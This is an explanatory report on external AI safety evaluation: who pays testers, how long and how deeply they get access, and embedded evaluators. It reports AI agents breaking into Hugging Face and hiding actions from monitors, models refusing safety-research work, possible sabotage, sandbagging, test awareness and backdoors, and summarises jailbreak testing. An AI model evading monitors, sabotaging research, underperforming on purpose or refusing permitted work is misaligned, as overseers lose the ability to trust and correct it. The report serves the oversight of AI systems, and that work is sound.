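A testing firm wants the developer that hired it to do so again. The safest report for the firm probably lists many faults, because the client would feel cheated by an empty one, but mostly faults that are easy to fix. A finding that forces the client to abandon a feature or miss a launch is much riskier for the firm. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable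 report. This is less of a concern when the client wants the truth for its own use. A bank that is about to let an AI agent move money, for example, has good reason to rehire a firm that finds a serious flaw in it. The risk is greater when the client mainly wants a report to show to somebody else.

A firm that sells defences has a reason to publicise failures, especially in products made by other companies. Cisco, for example, tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model that had become famous within days of its release in January 2025, and published the result on 31 January in *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. The researchers worked at the University of Pennsylvania and at Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before.

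The researchers took 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, covering six categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. They ran an automated jailbreaking method on each prompt, with the model set to give the least random answers. Software looked for refusals, and people checked the apparent successes. All 50 attacks succeeded. Cisco said the work cost less than $50.

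The same post reported success rates of 96 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86 per cent for GPT-4o, 64 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview. On 50 prompts, the gap between DeepSeek's R1 and Llama is two refusals. Fifty successes out of fifty could also come from a model that would resist about 6 per cent of such attacks in a longer test. So the figures support the claim that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview or Claude, but not that it was uniquely bad, which is how many readers will have understood "100 per cent".

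About two weeks before the post, Cisco had announced AI Defense, a product that tests AI models and filters their inputs and outputs. A reader who learns that a popular model blocks nothing may well want to buy a filter. But the test measured the model by itself, so the result doesn't show how many of the 50 attacks Cisco's product would have stopped. It also doesn't show how much real harm the answers would have enabled.

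Cisco's commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the result, because the method was clear enough for others to check. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The agency had its own reasons to make Chinese models look bad, but it wasn't selling filters. Cisco's interest probably did affect which model it tested and when, because a security company gets little attention for showing that an obscure model is unsafe or that a famous one is fairly safe.

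### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The closest experimental evidence on testers paid by the company they test comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator.

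The researchers studied 473 plants over two years and randomly put about half of them under a new system with these rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of money from the plant.
- A separate team went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, which are called back-checks.
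- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

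The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The average effect is modest, but it shows that better reports changed what the plants did as well as what the regulator read.

AI developers usually choose their own testers and often pay them, the same arrangement that caused the trouble. It is reasonable to expect some of the same bias when a regulator, a customer or the public relies on the report, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would be the same size.

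An emissions reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it, but two competent red teams can honestly disagree about the same model. A back-check of a red team's work would need the same version of the system, the same filters and a record of what the first team tried. Even then, it could confirm reported faults much more easily than it could prove that the first team should have found others. Gujarat's auditors could easily write down a false number, while a dishonest red team could mislead more subtly by concentrating its tests on the safe parts of the system.

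Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had many auditors who could do roughly the same job. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and an expert in biological risk can't do the job of one in computer security. The Gujarat regulator could also punish a plant for a bad reading, while a red-team finding often carries no penalty.

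Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so the main result doesn't show whether central payment would help much without random assignment and back-checks. A company that wants honest advice for its own use can still adopt parts of the package cheaply. The email assistant's owner could let its security department, rather than the product team, choose and pay the contractor, fix the fee in advance, and hire a second firm to repeat a random sample of the tests.

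### Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator and business partner

Who pays the testers became a public dispute in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. These are planned investments by both companies, so they are a poor guide to Accenture's fee.

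Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt its models, with a practice built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. NPR found that the two companies did not address the potential conflict of interest in their press releases on the evaluation work. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred reporters to the press releases.

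This conflict goes beyond a contractor's usual wish for repeat business. If Accenture's evaluators publish something alarming about Claude, its consultants may find Claude harder to sell, even if Anthropic takes the criticism well. But Accenture has to answer to clients when an AI system it installed goes wrong, so it has a strong reason to learn about faults, though a weaker one to tell the public about them.

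On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out several conditions for independence. AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators. Evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and have funding they can count on after an unflattering report.

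The letter doesn't forbid a company from paying its evaluator, so Apollo Research's fixed fees could satisfy it. Accenture would seem to fail the condition on other business, because a joint business group with 30,000 trained staff is significant. Some signatories run organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work, so they stand to gain if the condition becomes standard. The condition still seems good, because it removes a conflict of interest that individual evaluators can't remove by being careful.

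Anthropic's reasons for paying Accenture directly deserve some weight. It says the work is important and urgent, and there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help the firm evaluate models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

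Testers are also in short supply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. A consulting firm can move more people onto the job within months. The shortage explains why Anthropic might hire a large firm quickly, but not why the firm had to be one that sells Claude.

### What refusing payment leaves unsolved

Unlike Accenture, METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. CNBC reports that METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

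METR needs much of its money for staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that judging developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete with the developers on pay. An evaluator that refuses company money therefore needs donors who can afford to match company salaries.

METR accepts free use of the models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated without a fee. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) values the credits OpenAI supplied for the inquiry at about $400,000. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

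Free credits, unlike a fee, can't be used to pay METR's staff, but an investigator who can't do the work without them still needs the developer's goodwill. METR acknowledged this in a disclosure quoted by NPR, writing that free computing and work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but it also shows that refusing fees solves only part of the problem, because even $71 million can't buy access to a model that its developer doesn't want to share.

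Critics object to the donors too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies the objection to most of the organisations behind the open letter. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that support the evaluators. People also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One co-founder of an evaluation organisation had worked for OpenAI, for a university centre with money from the same circle of donors, and for one of the charities.

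Bak-Coleman compares this to oil companies whose investors fund the groups that inspect them. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning all the details. He made his map of the connections with extensive help from AI and says it isn't exhaustive. The map is evidence of ties, but he doesn't identify an evaluation whose conclusions they changed. Donors with shares in an AI company might want gentle reports, while donors who are frightened of AI might want alarming ones, and some may have both motives. Bak-Coleman would answer that the public has to be able to trust evaluators without guessing at their donors' motives, and he seems right about that.

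However, a rule against all past ties would exclude many of the people with the expertise to find problems. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with such expertise will probably have crossed paths. It is more practical to restrict current financial interests, disclose the remaining ties and use several evaluators with different funders.

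CNBC reported in October 2026 on a wider search for funders other than the developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants governments to license independent verification organisations. He fears that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large laboratories for revenue will start "rubber-stamping" their models. OpenAI and Anthropic supported two California bills on such organisations, which the governor has signed. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement but accepts California's rules in the meantime. An evaluator that approved a dangerous product could lose its licence. But licensing would do less to reduce evaluators' dependence on their clients if developers could still choose among the licensed firms.

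*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI signed first agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. One of these organisations normally charges a market fee, and another has refused to take any fee. If their findings on similar questions differed, outsiders would learn a little about whether the fee affects the results, though the two also differ in skills and subjects.

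From January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If "commission" means that developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois will have the same system that Gujarat's factories had before the experiment.

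## How much time and access testers get

Outside testers, no matter who pays them, can examine only the version of a system that the developer gives them, and only until the developer ends their access. Developers disclose these terms irregularly, and the figures they publish often measure different things.

A report could truthfully say that the same engagement lasted two weeks, ten working days, five days or two days, depending on what it counts. Suppose a developer gives a tester access to a model on a Thursday, two weeks before launch. The tester has access for 14 days, but only 10 are working days. The tester spends Thursday and Friday connecting test software to the model. The developer wants results by the end of the following week so that it has three working days to act on them, which leaves five days for testing. On the fourth of those days, the developer switches to a newer checkpoint,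 so the tester has only two days with the version most similar to the one customers will get.

### Disclosed testing windows since GPT-4

Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected. The list refers readers to the original sources for verified information, so rows based on it alone are unverified. The rows for Claude Opus 4.6 come mainly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The row for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows come from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) and *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express).

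AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is an organisation that builds biosecurity tests.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Calendar access before launch | Testing time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before | Not stated | Not stated | miclchen |
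| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | Not stated | "A number of weeks" | A February checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | Not stated | Several snapshots | miclchen |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 15 and 9 days | 12 and 6 days | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | Not stated | miclchen |
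| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | 7 days of access | An earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | One week | Not stated | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | Three weeks | Began on a first checkpoint | miclchen |
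| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Under a week | An early snapshot | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Not stated | Two weeks | Began on a first checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 11 days | 8 days | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2 to 3 days of red teaming | Not stated | miclchen |
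| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | An early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | Not stated | One-week windows | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days, then 10 for a second checkpoint | Not stated | Two checkpoints | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days (6 weekdays) | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
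| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None | None | None | Ticong |
| Gemini 4 Argon, announced September 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Under way in October | Not stated | The Indian Express |

The list includes only models for which somebody disclosed a duration, so these testing times may not be typical. They have also both risen and fallen. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to about three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6.

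Some apparent disagreements may come from how people count. OpenAI's system card for o3 listed METR's work as 15 days, while METR called it three weeks. They could both be right, since three weeks contain 15 working days. The larger gap in the table is that no row shows how many days a tester spent on the version the developer released, and several rows involve an early snapshot.

### Claude Opus 4.6

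The three outside engagements on Opus 4.6 show how much the value of a few days depends on the question.

AISI spent its three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research when used inside an AI company. According to its summary in Anthropic's system card, it found no sabotage, and it found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26 per cent of interactions, compared with 60 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 62 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. It could probably do this much in three days because it had a suite of tasks and results for two earlier models to compare with. But it tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios, and it warned that a model might sabotage research very rarely or wait until it was confident that nobody would notice.

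CAISI had one week to test the model on biology and one week to test it on computer security, though Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these were the same week. For security, CAISI gave the model hundreds of challenges and had it assist human specialists in sessions that spanned several days. This work uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. A week can evidently be productive when evaluators have their challenges ready and can easily recognise a success.

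Apollo Research received its first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to count its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

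That decision seems right, though a tester with a contract to deliver a report might have found it harder to make. It also shows why longer access can be worth more than extra staff. Apollo needed a different experiment, and repeating the old one would not have helped. AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, far less often than its predecessors. The two organisations used different tests, so both observations can be correct, but reading only one would be misleading.

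Anthropic's staff worked to a deadline too. Because expert red teaming takes longer than automated testing, they ran it on an earlier snapshot, then used automated scores to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model. They also used Claude itself to fix evaluation software "under time pressure". Anthropic thought this posed little risk for Opus 4.6, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

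One of Anthropic's trials also shows how a deadline can distort a measurement. Biology experts used a model to help write a laboratory protocol, and graders counted the critical failures in it. Groups using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, groups using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and groups using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Groups with more time had fewer failures, even though Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences, so the trial is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5.

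*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that outside testers got only days while Anthropic was releasing a model every month or two. The objection applies more strongly to Apollo's work than to CAISI's security tests.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in April 2025. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

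The complaints were also about which versions of its models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to fine-tune its models, which means training them further on specialised material, to see whether they could be made to do dangerous things. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop.

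OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required fine-tuning. It said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

If the list is right, METR had three weeks with o3, which suggests that not every tester had "just days". OpenAI's point about automation is also reasonable for tests that already exist, since a machine can repeat them overnight. Automation helps much less when a team needs to work out why its tests no longer give a clear answer, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6.

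Claims about checkpoints need checking for each release, because a small change in a model or its filters can greatly affect what a red team finds. With GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that AISI was unable to verify the final configuration properly. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account, however long the testers had spent on earlier versions.

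### The 20-day standard

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to give external evaluators appropriate access, information and time, which for most systemic risks and evaluation methods means at least 20 business days. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, also says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems".

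Of the windows in the table that opened after July 2025 began, only METR's with GPT-5 comes close to the 20-day period. METR received a checkpoint on 10 July, 20 weekdays before OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. But METR describes three weeks of evaluation, or about 15 working days, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the launch. SecureBio's six weekdays with GPT-5.5 are 30 per cent of the 20-day period, and AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 are 15 per cent.

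These comparisons don't prove that anybody broke the Code. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Charnock and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code requires. AEF-1 leaves even more room. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. A developer could argue that such an update isn't substantially novel, but nobody knows how novel a model's behaviour is until somebody has tested it.

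Over a window as long as 20 business days, the developer may change the model so much that testers' early findings no longer apply. A sensible arrangement would give testers several weeks with successive checkpoints, then a few days to repeat their most important tests on the release candidate with its final filters in place.

### What deeper access lets testers find

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it, and time as separate things, because a developer can give testers a lot of one and little of the others. They combine the three into access levels (AL1 to AL3). Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

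| Level | Model access | Information | Business days | What it helps a tester detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Outputs from several checkpoints; a version without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 | Obvious weaknesses, jailbreaks, a rough upper limit on dangerous abilities |
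| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; the probabilities behind each word; the filters' responses | Methods of internal tests, configuration of tools | At least 20 | Abilities hidden by refusal training, rare behaviours, gaps in the filters |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to internal values and filters; training with the tester's own objective | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Hidden behaviours, deliberate underperformance, weaknesses that outputs may never reveal |

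AL1 gives testers much more access than an ordinary customer gets. If the email assistant refuses to write a fraudulent letter, a tester can send the same request to the version without refusal training, then switch the filters off and on to see which safeguard blocks the letter.

Grey-box access can save time as well as reveal more. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one. If it starts a particular forbidden answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who sees only outputs could work all day without encountering it. A tester who can see the probabilities, and knows which answer to look for, can read the 0.1 per cent directly. Fine-tuning helps by undoing some of the safety training and bringing out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach.

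With white-box access, testers can examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They can also alter these numbers to produce behaviour that no prompt had produced. The evidence that these methods work comes mostly from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised might change that.

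More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Some backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) are very hard to find from outputs, even when the tester has the whole training dataset. A tester with one week will hardly have time to read a thousand pages of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the outside evaluation.

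Their scheme is useful for writing a contract, but its time requirements are inconsistent. They say AL1 testers have too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, yet they give those testers at least 20 business days, the same minimum as at AL2. By their own account, 20 days should be enough for both tasks. Nearly all the testing periods disclosed since 2025 would be too short for AL1, even where the testers' technical access was much deeper. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work and where they had failed.

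### What access costs the developer

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving testers access. A tester who learns how to get past a filter could leak the method or use it, and a version of the model without refusal training could help a dishonest tester carry out a cyberattack. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

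Giving testers access also takes staff time. Staff have to set up secure accounts, answer the testers' questions and supervise them, often while the company is preparing the launch. A longer testing window takes more of their time and may delay the release.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce most of these drawbacks. Testers can run many grey-box and some white-box methods through a controlled interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Developers can also set accounts to expire automatically, log what testers do, and have them read sensitive documents on site. A single liaison and standard terms would save some negotiation. Other industries use such measures routinely, so they are probably feasible, but the paper doesn't estimate what they would cost an AI developer. The measures would also do little to ease the pressure to launch, which may be the main reason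 testing windows are short.

Security concerns can also lead a developer or a government to withhold a model from testers altogether. Ticong reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Only selected US organisations could use the model, but that can't fully explain the decision, because AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, which had the same restriction.

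Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. The Trump administration had told both companies to hold them back until US authorities judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The policy changed in early October, after British lobbying. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

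AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the US framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release is also voluntary. Evaluators that rely on voluntary access can't plan a year of work around models they may never see.

### How far 15 working days go

A person who commissions a test has to estimate how much it can cover in the days available. In a hypothetical engagement, a firm has 15 working days to test a chatbot and spends five of them on setup, analysis and the report. Six testers, each working six productive hours a day, have a total of 360 hours for testing in the remaining 10 days.

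The client wants 12 areas of harm tested in three languages, which makes 36 combinations. Each gets 10 hours. If an attempt takes 20 minutes, including reading and recording the answer, the firm can make 30 attempts per combination, which could easily miss a failure that happens in one conversation in a hundred.

Small changes to the terms make a large difference.

| Terms | Testing hours | Attempts per combination |
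|---|---|---|
| As planned | 360 | 30 |
| 20 working days, with the same five days of overhead | 540 | 45 |
| 3 working days, one of them overhead | 72 | 6 |
| A new checkpoint halfway through testing | 180 on the new version | 15 on the new version |
| Long conversations that take two hours each | 360 | 5 |

Dropping one language would also raise attempts per remaining combination to 45, the same gain as five extra working days. But it would leave 12 combinations untested, and the testers would have to disclose that in their report. Automated attacks could add thousands of attempts, though someone would still have to check a sample of the results.

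The firm shouldn't divide its hours equally. It could spend the first two days making a few attempts at every combination, then put most of the remaining time into the areas that look weak or would cause the worst harm. A client can help by having accounts, documents and a contact person ready on the first morning. If this shortens setup by two days, the firm gains 72 hours, as much as all the testing time in the three-day version.

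### Academics have months, but usually after release

Two doctoral students who each work six hours a day for 120 working days have 1,440 hours, four times as many as the commercial team. They can abandon a bad experiment in the second month and start again. If they choose a model with open weights, they can also inspect its activations and retrain it without asking permission. This gives them the technical access of AL3, though they may know little about the model's training data.

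Academic researchers can rarely test a leading company's next product before its release. After release, they can test it through the public service, but the service's filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent them from collecting enough answers for a reliable estimate. Their findings also come too late to influence the original release.

Academics' work can still help the team with 360 hours. Inventing and debugging a new attack might take a commercial tester the whole engagement, but on the first day of testing they could try one that academics had already developed on an open model.

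## Testing a finished model or working inside the company

Until 2026, outside testers usually received a checkpoint shortly before release, which OpenAI has supported since GPT-4. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees.

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, lets an unfinished version write code for its own engineers in March, finishes training in May, and puts the model on sale in July. A tester who receives the model in late June can try to jailbreak it and measure its capabilities, but she can't find out whether the March version tampered with the company's code, whether anyone was watching it, or what behaviour the training rewarded. An evaluator embedded in the company could investigate all of this while the developer still had time to change the training.

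### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough.

Some of the most serious harm could happen before release. A model in internal use might start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, or corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo points out that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it. This is a good reason not to rely on release tests, but it doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have caught the problem. OpenAI's own staff worked inside the company and didn't prevent the attack.

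The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. A tester who has only the model can't examine either. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a flaw, undetectable by testing the model alone, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors.

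Apollo's remaining reason is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that this is why evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. An embedded evaluator could also read records of ordinary internal work, where the model was less likely to treat the task as a test. But this may only partly solve the problem. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe they do.

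Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns the argument into a list of claims that a developer should be able to support about subversion. Apollo uses that term for a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors.

| Claim | What an evaluator would need to examine |
|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | Training data, rewards and records of changes to the training |
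| Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest no tendency towards it | The model, and the tests the developer ran |
| The model never attempted it during internal use | Logs of internal use and the behaviour that monitors flagged |
| Someone would detect subversive reasoning | The model's written reasoning and the monitoring system |

An ordinary red team can work on the claim about evaluations with just a checkpoint, but it would need much more access to work on the others. Even with that access, an evaluator who searches a million records and finds no subversion has good evidence that it was rare or well hidden, but hasn't shown that it never happened.

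UK AISI describes a less demanding approach, testing at points when the risk is likely to have changed. A tester might return when a model in training beats earlier models on general benchmarks, or when the developer adds web search or lets customers fine-tune the model. This would catch some dangers earlier without having outsiders work inside the company, but it would reveal less about the company's procedures.

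Developers still need the final version tested. The owner of the email assistant buys a trained model and has an internal red team to follow each build, so that final test is probably the best use of an outside firm's time.

### Secrets, staff time and familiarity

Companies worry that embedded evaluators, too, could leak information to competitors, Reuters reports. Apollo Research replies that an independent evaluator can review sensitive details and publish only the conclusion. This protects the details, but readers have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

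In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, including some of their test questions. If an evaluator runs those questions on the developer's computers, the developer could copy them and train a later model on them. That model might then score well without being any safer.

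Embedding takes staff time from the evaluator as well as the developer. METR has placed six people at Anthropic, more than a tenth of its full-time staff. Even with access, a small team may have more material than it can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI in total. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

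Evaluators may also become too close to the people they assess. Someone who shares an office with a safety team for six months may come to like its members and accept their idea of a reasonable risk. The Defense Science Board gave the same warning about military red teams whose own bureaucracy "captures" them.

### METR's terms, from GPT-4 to the *Frontier Risk Report*

While still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It later said that people should not regard this work as an audit. The work was confidential, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the findings to influence the release. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the final version.

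METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, came from a much more open process. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI rather than a single product, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to a release.

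METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided what METR could disclose from their private information, METR wrote a public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR gave them notice by sending a draft one week before the planned publication date. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits that corrected details or added information.

The companies still had considerable power over the process. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

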